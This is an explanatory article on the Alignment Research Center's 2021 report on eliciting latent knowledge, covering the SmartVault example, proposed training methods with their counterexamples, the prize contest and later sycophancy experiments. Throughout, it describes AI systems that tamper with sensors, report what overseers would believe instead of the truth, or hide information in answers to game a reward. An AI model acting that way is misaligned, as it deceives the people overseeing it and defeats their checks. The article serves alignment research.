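# The Alignment Research Center's 2021 Announcement of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge"

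## What the Alignment Research Center announced in December 2021

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. The problem is how to train a model to report facts that it uses in its own predictions, including facts that people cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, presented the problem on 14 December 2021 in a post of about 200 words. The post linked to ARC's first technical report, a much longer Google document.

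Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded ARC in April 2021 to work on the theory of alignment, particularly how promising training methods might fail as AI systems become more capable. The ARC team that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities formed in 2022 and became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. Christiano wrote the report with Mark Xu of ARC and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022.

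In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu start from a predictor, a trained model that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show if someone carries out a given plan. A search program tries many plans and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans look good only because they involve tampering with the cameras, which then show happy people regardless of what is happening. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast that footage correctly, but the footage doesn't reveal it. A solution to ELK would be a way to train the model to report the tampering when people ask. The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond.

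### The claims in the post

ARC called ELK "an open problem which we believe is central to alignment". It argued for this in the report rather than in the post. The report presents ELK as one step in a larger plan for giving powerful AI systems goals that people could safely let them pursue.

ARC also recommended the report as the clearest way to understand which problems ARC was working on, how those problems fit into its plan "for solving alignment in the worst case", and how it did research.

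ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. People think about a room in terms of solid objects, liquids and other people, while a predictor might represent it as atoms. The predictor might also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting social trends from principles about how ideas spread without representing what any one person believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches messier than either of these. They note that researchers who look inside a large language model find some structures they recognise and much that they do not. If a model contains no obvious counterpart to "the camera is working", someone has to find out which combination of its internal quantities corresponds to that fact.

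The report expresses less confidence than the post that this mapping is the core difficulty. It describes a second difficulty alongside it, learned optimisation, in which training produces a model that itself learns or pursues goals as it runs. ARC was "very uncertain" whether the mapping problem made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved.

ARC claimed to present many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard and important. It did not claim a solution, and for each approach the report either describes a case in which it fails or explains why ARC expects one. ARC was still hopeful, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the outlook.

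In the rest of the post, ARC said it was hiring and offered to answer questions throughout December, "no matter how basic or confused". It wanted readers to understand how it judged progress well enough to start doing the work themselves.

### Training, knowledge and the worst case

Developers train the kind of model described in the announcement by gradient descent. A machine learning model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developers choose a loss, a formula that scores the model's output on the training examples, with lower scores for better outputs. For a model that predicts video, the loss measures how far the prediction is from what the camera recorded next. A computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this step many times.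 Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The developers control the loss and the training examples but not how the finished model arrives at its output, and they often cannot work that out by inspecting the model. Two models that give the same output on every training example have the same loss, even if they would give different outputs on an example outside the training set. This matters for honesty because people can only grade answers to questions they can settle themselves.

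Christiano and colleagues begin their formal statement of the problem with the "unaligned benchmark", the model a developer would have trained anyway, with its architecture, loss and training procedure. A solution to ELK must provide a modified architecture and training procedure that meet several conditions.

- The new model does the original job with a similar loss and in similar running time.
- Training it takes a similar amount of computation.
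- After producing its usual output, it can answer a question Q in ordinary language.
- It never gives an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer A′.

The last condition depends on what "knows" means, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" offers a set of signs rather than a formal definition. Suppose the question is whether someone has tampered with a camera, which is a concrete event with effects that people roughly understand. Suppose also that the model can predict how people use the relevant words, even in hypothetical cases, and that it forecasts the footage well because some feature of its internal computation reliably tracks tampering. Finally, suppose that its forecast on this input fits a world with tampering much better than one without. If the model still answers that the camera is fine, the report counts this as an answer the model knew to be wrong.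 This test doesn't require deciding whether the model is conscious or means to deceive.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" relies on human judgment to decide what a model knew, and says a formal definition is unlikely until someone has solved the problem. This is an imprecise basis for such a strict requirement, but the report argues that the methods it examines fail in cases where there is little room for dispute about what the model knew. For the same reason, it considers only narrow elicitation, meaning plain questions with unambiguous answers. If people have no concept for an event and so cannot ask about it, the model's not reporting it does not count as a failure.

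The worst-case standard is the most unusual part of ARC's approach. A training method must work however the model turns out to reason, and a single plausible failure rules it out. Christiano and colleagues apply the standard on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the model reasons internally.
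3. The builder explains what an honest model would do in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest model that the same training could produce.
5. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story does not hold together.

If the story survives, it is a counterexample, and the builder has to propose a new method. The breaker does not have to show that the situation is likely. For example, most of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a model of the world as a set of variables linked by probabilities, although any real model would probably be far messier. But a model could plausibly reason this way about some parts of the world, so a method that fails for a Bayes net does not meet the standard.

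The Alignment Research Center set such a strict standard mainly because it feared that a method that depends on people outwitting the AI might work until the AI reached roughly human ability, then fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to devise another. It also expected the standard to speed up research, since a few people can test many methods against simple imagined cases in the time it takes to run one experiment.

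### The older problem behind ELK

In the post, ARC described the mapping problem as closely related to ontology identification, the problem of finding how the concepts in an AI's model of the world correspond to human concepts. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues wrote that readers who think ELK is important should give significant credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment nonprofit, who were interested in the problem long before ARC was.

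The first treatment of the problem that Christiano and colleagues know of is "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems", from 2011. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goals refer to things in its model of the world, and the agent learns enough to replace that model with a better one in which those things no longer appear. The agent then needs a way to translate its goals into the new model. The paper proposes using bisimulation, a computer science technique for matching the states of two systems that behave alike. Christiano and colleagues believe that a counterexample much like the ones they raise against their own methods would defeat this proposal, but they add that the proposal was never meant as a worst-case solution.

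MIRI returned to the subject in 2016 with "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Jessica Taylor and colleagues. One problem it discusses is how to define a reward that depends on the state of the environment rather than on the AI's observations of it, which would be useful if the AI could tamper with its own sensors. Taylor and colleagues suggested learning a measure of distance between possible worlds, under which a world moves only a little from one moment to the next and nearby worlds respond similarly to the same inputs. The ARC authors sympathised with the intuition but could not find a promising way to apply it to ELK.

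The closest precedent is a discussion by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky under the heading "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". In it, someone trains a system on human verdicts about events, hoping it will learn about the events, but it learns to reproduce the verdicts. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same obstacle that defeats the simplest approach to ELK. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with mistakes in the human verdicts, whereas ARC mostly sets mistakes aside and asks whether training might favour copying human judgment even when the data contain no errors, because human judgment may be simpler to learn.

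Earlier writers often focused on borderline cases and wanted a translation between ontologies robust enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. ARC asked only for right answers in clear cases, such as a disabled camera. It also moved the problem from an agent that revises its own worldview to a predictor that developers train by gradient descent, a change that ARC calls mostly a matter of framing. And it was less willing than its predecessors to presume that the inside of a trained model looks like a "world model" at all. These differences don't amount to a new problem. The new material is the sequence of concrete methods and counterexamples, which is roughly what ARC had claimed in the post.

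### How readers received it

The announcement drew a large audience on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. By May 2025, the forum's index page on the subject, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, showed 228 points, 90 comments and three reviews for the post. It also listed more than two dozen follow-up posts published by the end of March 2022, some of them entries to a contest in which ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, introduced the problem to a wider audience using an imaginary language model that gives whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe.

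Reviewers on LessWrong mostly admired the post. One thought the report was very well made and valued how it had focused many people on a single question, but suspected that the wider audience did not realise how old the question was. Another, who said they had given up after the first few pages, called it a good example of how to present a concrete problem so that more people will work on it.

The most detailed review came from someone who had entered the contest as a newcomer to the field. This reviewer had learned most from watching the builder and the breaker at work, and recalled weekend retreats on ELK and a Berkeley community where it was a main topic of conversation in January and February 2022. The reviewer guessed that at least a hundred people had engaged with the problem, and quite possibly five hundred. This suggests that ARC's hope of drawing others into the work was realistic.

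The same reviewer found the report long, dense and short of context. Many readers had come away unsure whether ELK was the whole of alignment or a part of it. They also wondered where the predictor was supposed to come from, and whether the reporter, the added part of the model that answers questions, would itself have to be superintelligent. *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, posted under a pseudonym in March 2022, made the related complaint that the document kept moving between the worst case, which made the problem interesting, and the narrow case, which was all that readers were supposed to address for now. These are the impressions of a few enthusiasts, but enthusiasts were the readers most likely to persevere, so their complaints count against ARC's recommendation of the report as the clearest guide to its plan. One LessWrong commenter referred newcomers to Christiano's earlier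 essay "My Research Methodology" for the reasoning that had led to ELK.

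## The SmartVault example and the two ways a model could answer

In ARC's example, a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. It contains many sensors and actuators that a computer can operate in complicated combinations to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The predictor bases its forecast on the camera's recent footage and a candidate plan, which is a sequence of actions by the actuators. People can follow a few simple plans step by step, but most are far too complicated. People can still watch the forecast footage and judge whether the outcome looks good. The developers train another model to predict these judgments, and the search program uses that model's predictions to rank the plans.

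### How the search can pick a fake

This works as long as the footage shows what is happening in the room. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a simple counterexample in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. A plan that lets this happen produces excellent footage whether or not the diamond is there. The search ranks plans by their footage, and faking the footage may be easier than stopping a capable thief. It could therefore choose such a plan without the thief outwitting the system or anyone designing the system to deceive its owner.

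To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the search has narrowed its options to a real defence and a faked feed. The real defence keeps the diamond with probability 0.90, and because the camera is working, the footage also shows the diamond with probability 0.90. Under the faked feed, the thief always gets the diamond, but the footage still shows one with probability 0.99. The search compares 0.90 with 0.99 and picks the faked feed, because the camera would show the real defence failing but would almost never show the theft. The owner is then certain to lose the diamond, instead of having a 90% chance of keeping it.

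If the predictor had treated the camera as working normally, it would have forecast an empty pedestal after the theft and could not have arrived at 0.99. This is the sense in which Christiano and colleagues say it "knows" about the tampering. They point out that the missing fact is an ordinary one about a camera and a room, which people would easily understand if told.

The vault's owner could install more cameras, perhaps watching one another, or send someone to inspect the room. Christiano and colleagues thought these extra checks were sensible but didn't want to rely on them. A system that can plan around one camera might be able to plan around several, and nobody could be sure in advance how many would be enough. In the worst case, the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself. They also thought it dangerous for an owner to have to keep adding sensors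 to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. An owner could instead refuse to use any system that picks plans people can't understand, but if such systems turn out to be very effective, someone else will have a strong incentive to use one.

### Training a reporter on easy cases

ARC proposes asking the model instead. The predictor first infers what is happening, then turns the result into forecast footage. The developers attach a reporter to the end of the first stage, so that it can use everything the predictor has inferred. People then ask the reporter questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would happen.

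The reporter is hard to train because people can't reliably label the cases that matter most. The simplest approach is to train it on easy cases and hope that it keeps answering honestly in hard ones. The developers let a weak AI operate the vault, so people can work out what happened from the footage and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice. People label each case with the right answer, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.

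Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training the reporter on labeled answers would be enough. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and the most natural way to answer a question about it may be to translate that result into English. But a very different reporter would match the labels just as well.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues describe both reporters precisely by assuming that the predictor and the people who label the data each reason with a Bayes net. A variable in the predictor's net can stand for anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the variables for the earlier footage and the plan to their known values. It then calculates the probability of each combination of values for the other variables, including those for the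 later footage. If it predicts that a thief will fake the feed, some of these probabilities must reflect the fake. A person labelling a training case makes a similar calculation with a different net, but has also seen the later footage.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. A person might have a single variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the human values covers its coordinates. If they lie within the walls of the vault, the translator answers "inside the SmartVault".

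Real translations would be much harder to write down, and Christiano and colleagues have no general account of what such translations should look like or why they must exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality. A translation would then map the predictor's variables to reality, and reality to the human variables.

The human simulator takes only the earlier footage, the plan and the predictor's forecast footage, and calculates what a person would conclude from them. If the footage shows a diamond and a person would see nothing suspicious in the plan, it answers that the diamond is in the vault, even if the predictor's internal variables place the diamond in the thief's pack. The reporter may not have to learn from scratch how people reason, since a predictor that is good at forecasting a world with people in it probably already contains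 a model of them.

Two formulas state the difference exactly. They are adapted from code that Christiano and colleagues wrote for a simpler imaginary world based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. In that world the predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only how many cells are on in each large block and think in terms of moving objects. For the vault, each reporter's probability that the diamond is still in the room is:

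- Direct translator: Σ p(w) × d(w)
- Human simulator: Σ p(w) × h(w)

Here w is one possible course of events under the plan, p(w) is the probability the predictor assigns to it, and Σ sums over all the possibilities. The function d(w) is 1 if the diamond is in the room at the end and 0 if it isn't, and h(w) is the probability that a person who had seen only the footage and the plan would assign to the diamond being there.

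In the easy training cases, people always reach the right conclusion, so h(w) equals d(w) and the two formulas give the same result. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, and the labels don't favor either one. Which one gradient descent finds would depend on other factors, such as which is simpler to represent. Christiano and colleagues claimed only that they could not rule out training producing the human simulator. Under their worst-case standard, this was enough to reject training on easy questions alone, and they went on to try harder training cases and penalties aimed at the human simulator.

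### What each reporter does to the search

Suppose the search now ranks plans by the reporter's probability that the diamond is still in the room, and people believe whatever the footage shows because both plans are too complicated for them to follow.

| What the search ranks plans by | Real defence | Faked feed | Plan it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast footage, with no reporter | 0.90 | 0.99 | Faked feed |
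| Human simulator's answer | 0.90 | 0.99 | Faked feed |
| Direct translator's answer | 0.90 | 0 | Real defence |

Adding the human simulator doesn't help, because its answer depends on the same footage the search already used. It may even leave the owner worse off, with a reassuring answer as well as a reassuring picture. The direct translator gives the faked feed a score of 0, because the diamond is gone in every scenario the predictor assigns any probability to under that plan.

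If these were the only two plans, the reporter could be much less reliable. The faked feed would score higher than the real defence only if the reporter missed the theft in more than 90% of the possible courses of events. But a search through millions of plans will tend to find a fake that the reporter consistently misses, even if only one exists. A reporter that is right about most plans may still be wrong about the one the search picks.

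### Mistakes in the training labels

So far the labels have been perfect. Now suppose that people label 10,000 training cases and get 100 of them wrong because a fake fooled them. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator gives the true answer in those 100 cases, which training counts as errors, so its error rate is 1%. The two reporters no longer have the same loss, and the difference pushes gradient descent towards the human simulator. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point with a single wrong label, after which the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

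This applies only to mistakes that follow from what people saw. If the labellers had pressed the wrong key 100 times at random, the human simulator could not have predicted those errors either, and neither reporter would have gained an advantage. More data does not remove systematic mistakes, since people who fall for a certain fake will mislabel it each time it appears.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treated labelling errors as a secondary problem. Perfect labels would not guarantee a direct translator, so they wanted a training method that favoured one when the labels were perfect. Such a method would also tolerate a small number of errors, although nobody could know how many before finding the method. They estimated that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. The error rate in the invented case is more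 than 100 times too high.

Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic about reducing error rates. One proposal was to penalise an answer only when people are confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative. Another was to train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might have been fooled, so that people could leave doubtful cases unlabelled. Developers could also look for the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour and recheck them. These proposals seem reasonable for blatant cases, but the critic would have to be honest, and the researchers rely on other alignment techniques for that.

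### When a model knows that its answer is wrong

The human simulator's answer about the faked feed is plainly false. For it to count as a failure of ELK, the breaker also has to argue that the model understood the question and knew its answer was unambiguously wrong.

An answer is unambiguously wrong only in typical cases. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and leaves with the original has clearly stolen it. It is much less clear whether someone has stolen the diamond if they replace its atoms with new carbon atoms, one at a time, over many years.

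The best evidence that a model knew more than it reported is its own forecast. Suppose the developers score forecasts by log loss, a common formula that gives a penalty of −ln(p) when an outcome the model gave probability p occurs. After the theft, the predictor gives a probability of 0.99 to footage of a diamond. If the feed is fake and a diamond appears, the penalty is about 0.01. If the camera were working, the footage would show an empty pedestal, and the penalty would be at least 4.6. The forecast therefore scores well only if someone has tampered with the camera.

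A builder could still argue that a model which passed all of ARC's tests for knowledge didn't know. *two challenges for elk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes one way this could happen. To forecast a robbery, the predictor may have to keep track of what the thief and a security guard believe, and what other observers would believe. A reporter could learn to report one of these sets of beliefs instead of the predictor's own conclusions, and its answers would be right as long as the two agreed. The thief's beliefs would also usually be right about the diamond and help the predictor lower its loss, so ARC's tests would not easily distinguish them from the predictor's knowledge. This problem matters less in the SmartVault counterexample, where the forecast depends on the tampering itself.

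Narrow elicitation covers only plain questions with clear answers, which ARC called "straightforward" when it announced its prize contest. Christiano and colleagues thought such answers might even be enough for safety.

A narrow question can involve a complicated event. Suppose someone secretly replaces a chair at 7:05 with an identical one, using a technique that people don't understand. The model doesn't have to explain the technique, and it may even attribute the result to chance, but it must not answer that the chair looks the same because it has been there all along. People need to know whether the ordinary explanation for what they see is true.

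### Ramana Kumar's objection

In the comments on ARC's post, Ramana Kumar questioned whether this was a single problem. Kumar noted that footage never shows everything, so a labeller can't tell a good state of the world from a bad one that looks good. People would know the answer in that situation if they could see the whole state. Kumar distinguished this from a situation in which the state is so strange that people would have to think much harder to decide what the right answer is.

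The three authors replied slightly differently. Cotra agreed that ARC was setting aside the problem of strange states, with one exception. Even if a thief used technology that no human could understand, people would still understand that the diamond was gone, and ARC wanted the model to report that.

Christiano thought the distinction was real and that ARC was working on misleading evidence, but objected to sorting whole states of the world into those people understand and those they don't. Within a single state, some questions may have clear answers while others don't. Christiano gave the simplified example of a building with one normal room and one crazy room, where questions about the normal room remain easy, but added that in practice the clear and unclear parts would be much more mixed up.

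Xu suspected that Kumar's two problems might be the same phenomenon, and said that ARC wanted to solve some forms of the second. The model should be able to give the right answer about whether the diamond is there however alien the world becomes, because the world might become strange much faster than people could learn to understand it. Xu described the right answer as roughly the one people would give if their sensors were working as intended.

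Xu had also written that a diamond could be unambiguously present even if it was unclear whether any set of observations would reveal it. Kumar replied that ambiguity about the observations was the same as ambiguity about the diamond. If tiny robots are filtering what a person sees, the person could in principle disable them and look again. If no possible observation would settle whether the diamond is there, it is hard to say what makes the answer definite. ARC conceded that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but answered that one can easily imagine a simple universe, understood completely from the outside, in which the diamond has clearly stayed put although nobody inside could ever find out. This is a good reply for the report's counterexamples, where the breaker specifies everything that happens, but it helps less with a real system because nobody would have that outside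 view.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried instead about assuming that people are competent to make every judgment of interest until something goes wrong. Steiner did not object to picking out a set of judgments that people are competent to make and eliciting knowledge relevant to those. But what counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and Steiner expected trouble if anything was optimising for cases in which those details matter. The search in the SmartVault could do that. Christiano and colleagues set aside the atom-by-atom replacement as a borderline case, but if borderline plans score well, the search will pick them more often than their rarity would suggest.

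## The training methods ARC tried on paper, and later experiments

In ARC's game between a builder and a breaker, the builder's first proposal, training on easy questions, failed because it could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues usually began each new round with a loose idea that covered many methods, and the breaker tried to defeat them all at once. The builder added detail only if the breaker struggled to do this. Either player could stay informal as long as they could make any step precise on request.

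### Three attempts at better data

So far the labels have come from someone who watched the footage. The builder next proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the result. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copies the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

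The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as it can within human concepts. It checks for all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. It fails only when the predictor has also missed the trick, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so no training case favours the direct translator any more. The two reporters' answers differ later, if the vault's AI exploits something people have no concept for, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

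The builder could then try to teach people the missing concepts. AI assistants would propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, and the operator would use this knowledge to create and label harder cases. The assistants might be dishonest, but Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that people could prevent this with techniques such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

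The breaker objects to the amount of computation required. Gradient descent can find anything that predicts well, whereas science has to proceed by steps that people understand. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The assistants might therefore use up ELK's computation budget before people had learned everything the predictor had. A reporter that reasons within the best human understanding the budget allows would pass every training case and still miss some tampering.

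For the last attempt, the builder turns to imitative generalization, a search for the best-predicting model of the world that people could adopt. It works in three steps:

1. Define a range of changes that people could make to their own Bayes net.
2. Train a model to forecast what people, helped by AI assistants, would predict after making a given change.
3. Search for the change that produces the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

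This search could use as much computation as the original training, so it might find what the predictor found. A person would then operate the vault and label the results using the new net.

But the best net may have no variable for "diamond". It may discard every familiar variable, or keep the names but change what they stand for. People could use such a net to predict footage but not to label anything else. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe and a program that turns the simulation into video. People might eventually recognise which parts of the code correspond to ordinary objects, and their answer might then seem obviously right. But a training method needs a rule for recognising the right correspondence in any net, which is the ontology identification problem again.

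The breaker has to assume more to defeat each successive method. A plan that fools an observer is enough to defeat training on easy questions, but defeating imitative generalization requires a world in which the most accurate computationally feasible model doesn't represent everyday objects in a usable way. Such a world is much less obviously realistic, though still plausible enough to count as a counterexample.

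### Penalties on the reporter

The builder next tries regularizers, which penalise the human simulator for how it works. The reporter's training loss becomes:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. With perfect labels, training favours the reporter with the lower penalty.

| What the builder penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
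|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator contains a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to define human concepts in the predictor's terms. | If the predictor's net is large enough, the definitions take up more space than the human model. |
| Computation time | The human simulator works through the human net for every question, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's results. | Translation may involve much of a huge net, and the training questions may be easy for the human simulator. |
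| Dependence on late variables | The direct translator can find the diamond before the predictor has worked out the footage. | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true. |
| Working with many predictors | The human simulator needs only the footage, while the direct translator's definitions fit one predictor. | A human simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other. |
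| Inconsistency across inputs | The human simulator treats each case separately, so its answers may not fit together. | A bad reporter can adjust its answers to pass the checks. |

The penalty on late variables relies on the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor computes the forecast footage last, and the human simulator needs that footage. The direct translator needs only the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. The builder therefore penalizes each reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work without penalty.

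Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and escapes with the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the rip will show on camera. For illustration, if the predictor works out the theft at step 60 and the footage at step 100, the direct translator's penalty is 60 and the human simulator's is 100.

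In the breaker's counterexample, the robber first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can ever find out. Suppose the predictor works out the tampering at step 20. At that point, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter can answer "yes" immediately and receive a penalty of 20, while the direct translator has to wait until step 60. The bad reporter's rule is to say "yes" as soon as it finds a good argument that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. People are never fooled in the training cases, so the rule is just as accurate there as direct translation and sometimes faster.

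The penalty on inconsistency targets patterns that a single answer would not reveal. Christiano and colleagues imagine robberies in which the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of faking the footage. When the plan includes one innocent-looking memory operation, the chance of a fake rises to 49%. The predictor has learned about this effect, which people don't know about. If they see the diamond on camera after such a plan, they consider a real defence and a fake equally likely. Across many of these plans, the human simulator reports each explanation about 25% of the time but almost never both, although if the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator's reports show no such conflict, so people could penalise the odd pattern.

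A bad reporter could hide the pattern if it knew where human beliefs were wrong. Running the full predictor repeatedly to find those errors would take a lot of computation. But if the human net had size N and the predictor's had size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might find the same errors with very little. Christiano and colleagues called their general argument for this counterexample "very far from watertight".

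ARC still saw promise in several penalties. They thought that penalizing computation time and dependence on late variables gave direct translation a meaningful advantage, and they could not rule out a clever set of training questions that would make human simulation too slow. They also hoped to combine the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors with consistency checks. The idea that excited them most, though less developed, was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. The direct translator's answers should be consistent because they reflect the predictor's structure, and the human simulator's because it searches for a story that fits. They had no good account of what counts as a "reason" for consistency.

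Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked in the comments on ARC's post whether stacking such penalties would help. Christiano's answer relied on running many reporters. In an appendix on what they would do in practice, Christiano and colleagues propose training reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treating a plan as unsafe if any of them reports tampering. A penalty that accidentally favours the human simulator would then spoil only some of the reporters. They argue for believing a report of tampering even when most reporters disagree, because a reporter that does well in training and then fails is probably giving the answer a person would give.

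If ten reporters each had an independent 20% chance of being honest, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one was. The gain disappears if the same flaw makes all ten dishonest. The argument also fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. Christiano and colleagues expected that, without further research, the whole approach would "almost certainly break down" for models large enough to contain learned optimisation.

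### The prize contest

In early 2022, ARC invited outsiders to play the builder. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants could win $5,000 without solving ELK by proposing a method that survived every counterexample ARC had published. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered, if the idea seemed promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea. It also listed nine features of the hard case, including the possibility that no later action would ever reveal the tampering.

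ARC received 197 proposals by the February deadline. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. This suggests that the report covered the obvious options, although entrants who had read it may have stayed close to its ideas.

Some entrants began with two worlds that produce identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, so these entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that change with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates apparently random choices. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think the diamond had a 90% chance of being safe.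 Asked whether it is safe, the reporter answers "yes" for 90% of the predictor's possible states and "no" for the others, in a pattern unrelated to the diamond, so it earns the reward without revealing whether the diamond was stolen.

The largest group of prizewinners proposed instead to reward the reporter for giving answers that helped another AI do a task. The task was most often to guess the predictor's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, so entrants restricted the possible answers and added consistency checks. To describe how these proposals could still fail, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in its answers about facts the footage leaves open, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals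 that made it necessary.

Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the answers. If a robber raises a fake screen slightly faster in each attempt, the screen will eventually go up between two frames of the video. Little has changed in the room, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty works only if nearby internal states represent similar worlds. This may not hold for a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences, where a change as small as inserting the word "not" could reverse a belief.

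Other winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. An early predictor might be easy to translate, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center compared this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest. The proposal fails if the predictor starts to use a fundamentally different way of modelling the world. Even if the predictor relies on it only slightly at first, the direct translator needs a whole new set of definitions at once, and simulating a human for that part may be simpler.

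### Tests on trained models

A counterexample on paper describes a possible failure without showing how often it would happen. The Alignment Research Center told entrants that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Experiments can provide evidence about how often they do, but only for the models and questions that researchers test. A good result does not meet the worst-case standard, because the training method might still fail on a model that reasons differently.

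In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) test a method for learning from flawed feedback, motivated partly by ELK. They attach a description of the judge, including its flaws, to each training example. After training, they describe a better judge that the model has not encountered and test whether the model's behaviour improves.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model saw a label showing how easily the judge could be swayed. In the test, the label described a strict judge with s = 0. They ran each version nine times.

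| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

With correct labels, the average combines six runs that learned to follow the label and three that stayed sycophantic. The test also required less generalization than it may seem. Whenever s was below 1, which also happened during training, the model got more reward for correcting the user than for agreeing.

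For the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing labelled as progressive or conservative, then asked for "UNBIASED" writing. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop seen without them. The judge and the model that wrote the training examples came from the same family, and the researchers treat the figures as showing the direction of the effect, not its exact size.

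Several contest entrants had proposed a similar method, in which a reporter learns from a series of increasingly careful judges and then answers as an ideal judge would. ARC objected that a model could learn how the label describing each judge affects the feedback, yet still behave badly when the label describes a judge who never gave any. The new results are encouraging for small models, but both experiments involved only facts that people could check.

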